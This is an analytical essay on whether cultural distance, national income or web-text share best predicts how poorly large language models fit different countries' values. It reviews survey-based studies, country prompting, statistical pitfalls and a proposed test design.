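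The results come mostly from single runs with few human judges. Vij and colleagues also tried an AI judge, which disagreed with the humans on 18.9% of Japanese replies and 15.0% of Telugu ones. Errors of that size could hide real gaps between languages or create false ones, so a developer who relies on an AI judge needs people to check it in every language.

Singapore's media and digital technology regulator, IMDA, has run its own regional exercises. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* describes the first, in which people from nine Asia-Pacific countries looked for cultural stereotypes in four models' everyday answers, in English and regional languages. Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages* adds that 86.1% of the incidents took only one prompt. The 70% is a share of incidents rather than a failure rate, so it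 depends on how many prompts participants wrote in each language. If they wrote 70% of their prompts in regional languages, the models would have been equally biased in English.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes the next round, in which participants from 14 Asian countries looked for leaks of private data, so we can't tell from it whether stereotyping has declined. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, IMDA officials warn that safeguards that look robust in English can fail in other languages. This gap may be closing for the strongest models, at least on simple requests. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on single harmful requests in 2026, it found minimal differences between seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, though all seven have more text available than Telugu or Swahili.

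### Telling the model the country

Country prompting means telling a model to answer from a particular country's perspective or for a user there. It became a popular remedy after a 2024 study by Tao and colleagues, which compared five GPT models with survey data from many countries and found that all five gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, which summarizes the study, reports that naming a country brought the later versions closer to its people's values in 71% to 81% of countries but did not help in the rest.

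*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, July 2026) tested four newer models on 101 World Values Survey questions, using 13 country-language pairs such as Egypt with Arabic and Kenya with English. For each pair, the researchers asked every question in four ways: in the local language with no country mentioned, after the statement "I am from [country]", with an instruction to answer as if from that country, and with a request to predict how someone from there would answer.

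For each prompt, they measured the gap between the model's answer and the distribution of people's answers, and compared it with the gap for the model's plain English answer. The average improvement divided by the plain English gap is the share of the gap that the prompt closed. A negative share means the prompt made the fit worse.

| Model | Local language only | User states their country | Model answers as a local | Model predicts a local's answer |
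|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −11% | −2% | 6% | 11% |

Changing the language alone barely improved the fit overall and made Qwen's noticeably worse. In the audit of institutional questions, by contrast, switching from English to Chinese largely determined which country's rules a model assumed. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that uses Chinese tax rules correctly has also adapted its values.

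The prompts that worked best least resemble ordinary use. People who want advice may say where they live, but they seldom ask how a typical person in their country would answer a survey. GPT-5.4 closed a fifth of the gap when it was asked to make that prediction, but only a fiftieth when a user just stated a country. The model therefore had information about other societies that it did not use by default. That may be appropriate, since a user who says "I am from Jordan" isn't asking for the average Jordanian's opinion.

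The percentages understate how well the prompts worked, because Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer with the answers of a population. If a country splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, either answer is 0.5 away from the population, and no prompt can close that gap. They also collected only one answer from each model to each version of a question, so individual results are noisy, although averages over many questions are steadier. Gemini hedged or refused on a fifth of the predictions, especially in Arabic, and its results leave these out.

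Prompting helped most in countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India, China and Kenya, and least in Britain, Canada and the United States. The models adjusted well on religion but poorly on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 predicted much more trust in India than people there reported, and did not predict the unusually high trust people in China reported. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models handle large, familiar contrasts between countries better than the details of institutions. Models built for Arabic, Russian or Hindi speakers did not beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini at predicting answers in those languages.

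*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested models' advice instead of their survey answers and found more hopeful results. The study used written profiles of 75 countries to create 9,261 everyday situations, such as an Indonesian host deciding whether to open a birthday present in front of the guest (the norm in the profile is to wait). Three open models gave free-form advice, and AI judges compared it with the norm in the profile.

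When the models were not told the country, their advice fitted local values more often for five English-speaking countries than for the rest, by 22 to 26 percentage points. Telling them the country cut this difference to between 7 and 9 points, but still only 58% to 75% of all their advice fitted. When they chose between two options instead, 76% to 87% of their choices fitted, so a multiple-choice test would have overstated how well they advise people.

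Arif and colleagues also looked at the numbers inside each model just before it began to answer. Naming the United States changed these numbers less than naming any other country did, which suggests that the models already answered roughly as if they were in the United States. When naming a country changed the numbers more, that country also tended to gain more from being named, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. Distances between countries inside the models correlated less strongly with distances in the World Values Survey, at 0.28 to 0.52 across 43 countries.

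### What a cue can make worse

Models that respond to correct information about a country also respond to false information. When the prompt named the country but stated the opposite of its documented norm, all three of Arif and colleagues' models gave fitting advice less often than they had with no information at all. The share fell to 16% to 18% for two models and 43% for the third. An assistant that looks up local customs online and finds an inaccurate page could therefore give worse advice than one that looks up nothing. Training on examples with false norms raised the share of fitting advice in these cases to between 85% and 93%, but made results slightly worse when the stated norm was true.

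A correct country cue can also make the reply worse for the person who gives it. Suppose an atheist in Amman mentions Jordan when she asks how to plan her father's funeral. The cue will probably make the reply more religious, since country prompts change answers about religion more than answers on any other subject. A more religious reply would suit most Jordanians, but it might be the opposite of what she wants.

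Choenni and Shutova (2025), in *Self-Alignment*, gave the model evidence of local values instead of only a country's name. They put five survey questions in the prompt, each with the majority answer from the target country. For American values in English, this improved Llama 3's answers to 73% of the questions on which it had not always agreed with the majority. It also helped in other languages, to varying degrees. But the test measured only agreement with the majority, so a model that always gave the majority answer would have had a perfect score despite ignoring every minority view.

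The trade-off between fit and diversity is clearest when developers train models on survey answers. In *Aligned but Flattened* (September 2026), this training improved the fit, but it also made the models portray people from different countries as more alike and narrowed the range of answers. Zhang and colleagues found that people's answers to a question covered 3.6 options on average, while the untrained models' answers covered a little over two and the trained models' answers close to one.

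That result is about training, and it doesn't show that naming a country in a prompt has the same effect. The prompts for the untrained models already gave a person's country, age, education and other details, but the models' answers still differed less between countries than real people's do. This loss of variety was much smaller than after training.

Training can also move misfit from one group to another. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes further training of Bielik, a Polish model, on the five demographic groups it matched worst. Its measured misfit fell by 16.8%, and the match improved for all five groups. But after training, the worst-matched groups were entirely different, changing from older Americans to older Chinese people. Testing only the original five groups would not have revealed this change.

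### Forecasting from default behaviour

A forecast based on default behaviour still applies to the many people who give no cue about where they live. Someone in Nairobi who asks in English how to refuse a loan may write much the same prompt as someone in Ohio. A developer can add the country from account settings, but this will be wrong for some travellers and emigrants, and a company that builds its own product on the model may leave the country out.

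When the product tells the model the country, the old forecast based on distance can mislead. Suppose the correlation between misfit and distance is 0.7 by default. Suppose also that naming the country cuts the part of misfit related to distance to a third, about as much as it cut the advantage of English-speaking countries in Arif and colleagues' test, and changes nothing else. The correlation would fall to about 0.31. Among forty countries, the five most distant would then include only about one of the five with the worst misfit, down from two or three. A developer who followed the old forecast would send most of the testers to places where naming the country had already removed much of the misfit.

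The remaining misfit would also involve different topics. In Egypt, a forecast based on the model's default answers might lead testers to focus on religion, where telling the model the country helps most, when the remaining problems were more likely to involve trust in courts and officials. It makes more sense to test the product on a sample of realistic requests, with the language, instructions and location data it will have in use, and then repeat them without the country. The difference would show how much telling the model the country helps and where the model overcorrects.

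It may still be worth including distant countries in that test. Naming the country often changes the answers most for these countries, so a wrong location, a false web page or a stereotype could also do the most damage.

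## Whether distance predicts misfit

The case for forecasting misfit from cultural distance still rests mostly on the correlation of −0.70 that Atari and colleagues found in 2023. They tested only one GPT model, now long out of date. But later studies have used much the same design. They put survey questions to a model, score how well its answers match each country's, and look for facts about countries that predict the score.

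### The 2023 result

Atari and colleagues used the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, with answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations. They asked the model each question 1,000 times, roughly the size of a national sample, and kept 262 variables after cleaning. Each nation's similarity score was the correlation between its people's average answers and the model's across these variables. Among the 49 nations with a published cultural fixation index (CFst), which measures cultural distance from the United States, similarity to the model fell as distance rose.

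The model's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from those of nations including Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. But even the closest nations were not necessarily very similar to the model. When Atari and colleagues reduced the answers to a few underlying components, the model was an outlier on the third and fourth, so part of its pattern of answers matched no nation in the survey.

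They also asked the model which two of three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", were most closely related, a task that has little to do with values. People in WEIRD societies tend to choose words from the same category (hair and beard), while people elsewhere more often choose words with a practical connection (shampoo and hair). The model's choices were most like those of Dutch, Finnish, Swedish and Irish participants. This supports a Western lean, but not a specifically American one, since Sweden is as far from the United States on CFst as Japan is.

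If the 49 nations were independent cases, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.82 to −0.52. A rank correlation, which limits the influence of a few extreme nations, was −0.72. So distance and similarity were very probably related for this model.

It is more useful for a developer to know how much the forecast improves. Someone who knows nothing about a country can only guess the average similarity score, and will typically be wrong by one standard deviation. A predictor with a correlation of $r$ reduces that error to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ standard deviations. A correlation of 0.70 therefore cuts the typical error by 29%, to 0.71 standard deviations.

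### Income as a rival

Atari and colleagues also correlated similarity with three simpler facts about a country. The last column of this table shows the result of applying the same formula to each.

| Predictor of similarity to the model | Correlation | Cut in typical forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| CFst from the United States | −0.70 | 29% |
| Human Development Index | 0.85 | 47% |
| National income per head (log) | 0.85 | 47% |
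| Share of people using the internet | 0.69 | 28% |

These figures were meant to check whether the model resembled people in rich, developed and connected societies. If so, similarity should rise with all three, and it did. But a developer would see them as alternatives to CFst, and two of them correlated more strongly with similarity than CFst did, even though CFst had an advantage. CFst and the similarity scores both come from the World Values Survey, though from different waves, while national income comes from elsewhere. A quirk in how one country answers surveys could therefore affect both CFst and the similarity scores and strengthen their correlation.

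The correlations may not be comparable, because Atari and colleagues don't say how many nations they used for the other three. They could have used up to 65, and the extra nations could have raised or lowered the results. If they used the same 49, the interval for income would be about 0.75 to 0.91, which overlaps slightly with the interval for distance. Income is therefore likely, but not certain, to have the stronger correlation.

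Even if income is the better predictor, distance might still add something to it. How much it adds depends on the correlation between the two:

$$\Delta R^2 = \frac{(r_{SD} - r_{SI}\,r_{DI})^2}{1 - r_{DI}^2}$$

Here $S$ is similarity, $D$ is distance, $I$ is income, and $\Delta R^2$ is the extra share of variation that distance explains. Income alone cuts the typical error by 47%. If the correlation between distance and income were −0.82, adding distance would not improve on that. If it were −0.6, using both would cut the error by 53%, and if it were −0.5, by 58%. So these results neither support nor refute the premise that an index adds something to simpler facts.

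The practical difference is modest. If misfit behaved like these similarity scores, using distance alone would identify about 2.5 of the five countries with the worst misfit out of forty, and using income alone would identify about 3.2.

Qi and colleagues got a similar result by measuring each of the five parts of WEIRD separately, for example by years of schooling or a rating of political rights. They used all five together to predict how well their GPT-3.5 model matched each country. Only income and being Western were significant. Income was the stronger predictor, and being Western only just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.047). East Asian countries and Russia matched fairly well when the prompt named the country, although China is quite far from the United States on CFst. Henrich objects to splitting the term up this way because it was a slogan, not a theory, but a predictor can be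 useful for forecasting without a theory behind it.

Income may predict misfit because richer countries supply more of the training text, or because wealth goes with the values that models have. Knowing the reason helps to identify where income will fail as a predictor. On the Inglehart-Welzel map, economic factors account for most of the differences between countries in self-expression values but far less of the differences in secular values. Income should therefore predict misfit poorly for rich societies with traditional values, such as the Gulf states. An index of cultural distance is most likely to improve the forecast for these societies.

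### Web text and the world average

Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, looked for other predictors of fit. They had five American and five Chinese models answer Hofstede's survey as an average person from each of 20 countries, so the study tested country prompting rather than default behaviour.

The models gave much the same middling answers for every country, so their error for a country depended mostly on how far that country was from the average of all 20. India had the smallest error only because it was close to that average.

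To correct for this, Sukiennik and colleagues divided each country's distance from the average by the models' error, so a high ratio means the models were accurate for an unusual country. The United States scored highest at 1.99, followed by Germany at 1.13, and Bangladesh scored lowest at 0.59. The ratio correlated strongly with the share of web content in a country's main language and with its total GDP.

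Most of that correlation could come from the United States, whose ratio is more than seven standard deviations above the mean of the other 19 countries. Even if those 19 showed no relationship between ratio and web content, the United States alone would produce a correlation of about 0.74 if it were equally extreme on both. The measure of web content is also crude, since it credits Portugal with text that Brazilians wrote.

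Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) concluded in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* that the amount of text alone can't explain fit. They had models give a percentage for each answer to 144 World Values Survey questions, then compared these with the real percentages in 66 countries and regions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but only 0.786 for Egypt and 0.788 for Myanmar. Slovakia and Mongolia scored surprisingly high, making them exceptions to the idea that more text means better fit.

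As a baseline, Liu and colleagues also calculated how well the average of everyone's answers matched each country. For Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, that average did better than DeepSeek-R1. The model probably scored well there because those countries' opinions are fairly typical, not because it had learned much about them.

A model that hedges will be close to typical countries and far from unusual ones, whichever way they are unusual. Distance from the world average is therefore another alternative to distance from the United States as a predictor of misfit. Both distances can be calculated from the same survey, so a test of the American scale should include distance from the world average.

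### Two tests outside the values surveys

Income predicted model error much less well in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026). Powdthavee and Geiger asked four models to predict what people in 125 countries believe about how many of their fellow citizens would give up 1% of their income to fight climate change. The models made smaller errors in richer countries and in those with more internet access. But income per head explained only 11% to 27% of the variation in error, depending on the model, and internet access 8% to 24%. Knowing a country's income would improve a forecast of the model's error by only 6% to 15%, compared with 47% in the 2023 study.

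These predictions test what a model knows about other people's beliefs, which may have little to do with the advice it gives. But they show that a predictor can be strong for one kind of outcome and weak for another. Powdthavee and Geiger didn't test cultural distance.

Distance and the amount of text are hard to separate because the countries that differ most from the model's reference population often also have little text online. Kawasaki (2026), in *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries*, partly avoided this problem by studying only one language. He tested whether ten models knew which words people use in each country. For example, a car is a "coche" in Spain but a "carro" in much of Latin America. He then compared two predictors: the amount of web text from a country and how much its vocabulary differs from Spain's, which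 the models generally knew best.

The amount of text usually mattered more when the models judged one word at a time, answering yes or no, while distance usually mattered more when they chose from a list of words. Chile has the fourth-largest amount of text but one of the vocabularies farthest from Spain's, and all ten models scored lowest on it in the list format. Equatorial Guinea has the least text but the third-closest vocabulary, and it came last on average in the yes-or-no format and third in the list format.

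The study measured vocabulary rather than values, and 21 countries are too few for much confidence in either result. But it gives a reason not to rely on one kind of test when deciding whether text or distance predicts better. A developer would want to compare them in the format users see, which is usually neither a yes-or-no question nor a list.

### How much a person's country explains

In 2026, Wightman and colleagues asked the more basic question of how much it helps to know a person's country at all. They put value questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They then scored how closely each person's answers matched each model's.

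Country alone explained between 7.3% (for Mistral Large) and 27.8% (for Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in these scores. Fifteen social traits, including education, religion and income, together explained about the same amount or less. Country and traits combined explained more than either alone, up to 42.8%.

These figures are the most that any index of national distance could explain in this data. Wightman and colleagues' analysis could give each of the 30 countries its own level of fit, whereas an index has to predict all 30 levels from one number per country. If country explains 20% of the variation between people, an index that has a correlation of 0.7 with the countries' average fit explains about 10% of the variation between people. Such an index could still be useful for choosing test countries, but it would be little help in predicting which users a model suits.

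On Schwartz's 21 questions about abstract values, country explained far less for most models, including the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, than it did on the other questions. Social traits mattered more than country for these models, while Claude Opus 4.6 was a clear exception. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to the other questions, on topics such as climate change and gay rights, may reflect a country's political climate and media. An assistant gets requests about both abstract values and topics like these, so the value of a national forecast will depend on the mix.

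Sweden had the best average fit and Bulgaria the worst. Distance from the United States does not predict Sweden's first place, since Great Britain, Germany and Poland are all closer to the United States on CFst. But the result makes sense if the models are more secular and self-expressive than Americans, as other tests have found.

Across the sample, models' answers agreed more with those of people who were educated, comfortably off and not religious, so Sweden might also have come first because it has more such people. Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents to give every country a similar mix of these traits, but this hardly changed the gaps between countries. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the countries' averages fell only from 0.0249 to 0.0241.

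This doesn't rule out national wealth as the cause. The survey records income by tenths of each country's own distribution, so a Bulgarian in the top tenth is coded the same as a Swede in the top tenth. Reweighting on that measure can't show what would happen if Bulgaria were as rich as Sweden.

The study has other limits. All the prompts were in English, and a model's survey answers may not reflect the advice it gives. Wightman and colleagues dropped eight questions because at least one model wouldn't answer them, and most of these were about controversial topics or specific institutions, where misfit could be especially large. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which had the highest overall scores, also tended to choose the middle of the scale, where an answer is never very far from anyone's.

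### Countries as relatives

In all these correlations, each country counts as a separate piece of evidence. But Norway, Sweden and Denmark have similar languages, a shared history and much contact with one another. If a model suits one of them, it will probably suit all three, and then anything else they share, such as cold winters, will appear to predict fit.

Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, measured how misleading this can be. They simulated pairs of national characteristics with no causal link between them, but made countries similar on both if they were near each other or shared cultural ancestry. An ordinary regression should produce a false positive in about 5% of such datasets. It did so in up to 77% when the characteristics clustered strongly by location, and in 36% when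 they clustered strongly by ancestry.

The usual remedies often failed. Controlling for latitude, for example, still produced false positives in more than half of the simulations with strong spatial clustering. Claessens and colleagues then reanalysed twelve published correlations, using the distances between countries and the family tree of their languages. Six were compatible with no association.

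Atari and colleagues checked whether geography could explain their result, and the relationship with cultural distance remained strong. But countries that are far apart can still share cultural ancestry. Canada, Great Britain, Australia and New Zealand were all among the nations closest to the model they tested, and all share their main language and much of their history with the United States. That shared history could both make them close to the United States on CFst and put text like theirs into the training data.

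If the 49 nations contained only as much information as 20 independent ones, the interval around the correlation of −0.70 would widen to run from −0.87 to −0.37. It would still exclude zero, but it would be much harder to say whether income or distance is the better predictor.

Related countries can also make a forecast look better than it is. If researchers fit it to data that include Sweden and Denmark and then test it on Norway, it can succeed just because Norway resembles them. The developer needs to know how accurate the forecast is in a region with no closely related countries in the data.

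### Why a small distance can leave a large error

Machine learning researchers have studied a related problem mathematically. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained in one setting, the source, will work in another, the target. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used by someone new. Their simplest result is

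$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + d_1(D_S, D_T) + \min\{E_{D_S}|f_S-f_T|,\; E_{D_T}|f_S-f_T|\}$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the error rates of a classifier $h$ in the source and the target. The term $d_1$ measures how much the inputs differ. For the filter, this is how different the new person's email is. The last term measures how often the correct label differs for the same input. It is small for spam, because people mostly agree on what spam is.

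People agree much less about values. Suppose users in two countries send an assistant exactly the same requests. The assistant's reply is wrong for 5% of requests in the first country, and the right reply differs between the countries for 30% of requests, such as requests for advice on how to tell a father that his son won't join the family business. The assistant could then be wrong for as many as 35% of requests in the second country, even though the distance between the two sets of requests, $d_1$, is zero.

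A survey-based index is closer to the last term than to $d_1$, since it compares people's answers to the same questions. But it averages over the survey's questions rather than users' requests, and it can't show how often the model is already wrong in its reference population.

The bound is only an upper limit, so a large distance doesn't guarantee a large error either. Ben-David and colleagues also give a more practical version, which estimates the difference in inputs by training a classifier to tell source examples from target ones. Liew and colleagues used almost the same method to measure cultural distance from survey answers, and their classifier was right about 95.5% of the time in comparisons with the United States. If users' requests were that easy to tell apart, this term alone would be at least 0.91, and the bound would allow an error rate of over 90%, which is too loose to be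 useful.

The practical version also replaces the disagreement about labels with the combined error of the best single rule for both settings. This helps explain why naming the country can reduce misfit. A rule based only on the request has to give a Swede and an Egyptian the same reply to the same request, while a rule that also uses the country can give each a different one, so the error of the best rule falls. Adding the country also makes it possible to tell the two settings' inputs apart perfectly, which raises their measured distance to its maximum, so distance can rise while misfit falls.

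The theorem covers yes-or-no classification, and an assistant's advice is far more open-ended, so the percentages here are only illustrations. The reasons distance may not predict error should still apply.

### The precedent of Many Labs 2

Many Labs 2 found that a WEIRD split mattered for only three of 28 psychology studies, but its test could easily have missed real cultural differences. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues simulated how often the test would have detected an influence of culture on a typical effect. It would have detected the difference 4% of the time if the effect were half as large in the countries most distant from the United States, and only 28% of the time if the effect disappeared there.

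At these rates, 28 studies would produce on average about one significant result if culture had a moderate influence, about eight if it had a strong one, and well below one if it had none. Three significant results may therefore be weak evidence that culture did matter. However, the simulation assumed a typical effect each time, and about half of the original findings failed to replicate anywhere.

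The main problem was where the participants lived. The average sampling site had a CFst of 0.055 from the United States, compared with 0.069 for Germany and 0.234 for Egypt. Tests of AI can have the same problem. Suppose distance and fit have a correlation of −0.70 worldwide. A study whose countries cover only half the usual spread of distances should expect a correlation of about −0.44, and a study confined to Europe could easily have such a narrow spread.

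A test is also weaker when it covers too few countries. If distance has a correlation of 0.3 with misfit once income is accounted for, a study of 20 countries would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take around 85 countries, slightly more than the 80 in the original CFst data. Collecting thousands more answers in each of the 20 countries wouldn't make up for the small number of countries.

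Before their reanalysis, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues picked four studies for which both theory and earlier evidence predicted cultural variation, and found it in two. Researchers testing an assistant could likewise use theory to predict which topics should vary, such as care for ageing parents, and which shouldn't, such as fixing a spreadsheet. If misfit rose with distance for spreadsheets as well, language skill or the judges' standards would be a more likely cause than values.

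### A test that could settle it

For a decisive test, researchers would need to choose an index in advance. The existing indices rank countries quite differently, and researchers can also choose among several survey waves and starting countries. Someone who chose after seeing the results could probably find a combination that seemed to predict misfit. The researchers should publish the full ranking of countries before they collect any data on misfit.

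They should then choose countries for which distance and income predict different results, because even a large sample can't separate the two if every distant country in it is also poor. Peru and India, for example, are much poorer than Japan, Sweden and Norway but closer to the United States on CFst. An assistant should suit Peruvians better than Norwegians if distance matters more than income, and Norwegians better if income matters more.

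The study should measure the assistant's behaviour. In each country, adults with varied levels of education could ask the assistant for something they had recently wanted help with, and it would reply as it does in the real product. They would compare its reply with a version that a local writer had adapted, because a person's tendency to rate everything highly matters less when they compare two replies. Local judges would decide whether any failure came from values, language or missing facts. The researchers should run the test with and without the user's country in the prompt, because the index might predict misfit only when the model lacks that information.

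Sampling 200 people in each of 80 countries means 16,000 requests. If the true rate of value misfit averaged 15%, each country's estimate would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. If the true rates also had a standard deviation of 5 points across countries, this sampling error would reduce a true correlation of 0.70 to an observed correlation of about 0.63, which is tolerable. Recruiting local writers and judges in so many countries would account for most of the cost.

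To score the forecast, the researchers would fit it on every region but one, predict misfit in the region they left out, and repeat this for each region. The index would have to predict misfit better than a forecast based on income, web text, internet access and distance from the world average. Powdthavee and Geiger's climate study shows why such baselines matter. In held-out countries, their best model was off by an average of 4.60 percentage points, only slightly better than the 4.79 points for an ordinary regression on a few national statistics.

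The test should also include models with different reference populations, to separate the effect of distance from that of other facts about each country. The researchers should then apply the same forecast, unchanged, to the next generation of models, because a developer always needs the forecast for a model that nobody has tested yet.

Finally, they should define success beforehand. For a developer with forty countries and five test teams, a sensible measure is how many of the five countries with the worst misfit the forecast identifies. If a forecast based on income and web text identifies three, and adding cultural distance doesn't raise that number, the developer can leave cultural distance out, even if its effect is statistically significant.
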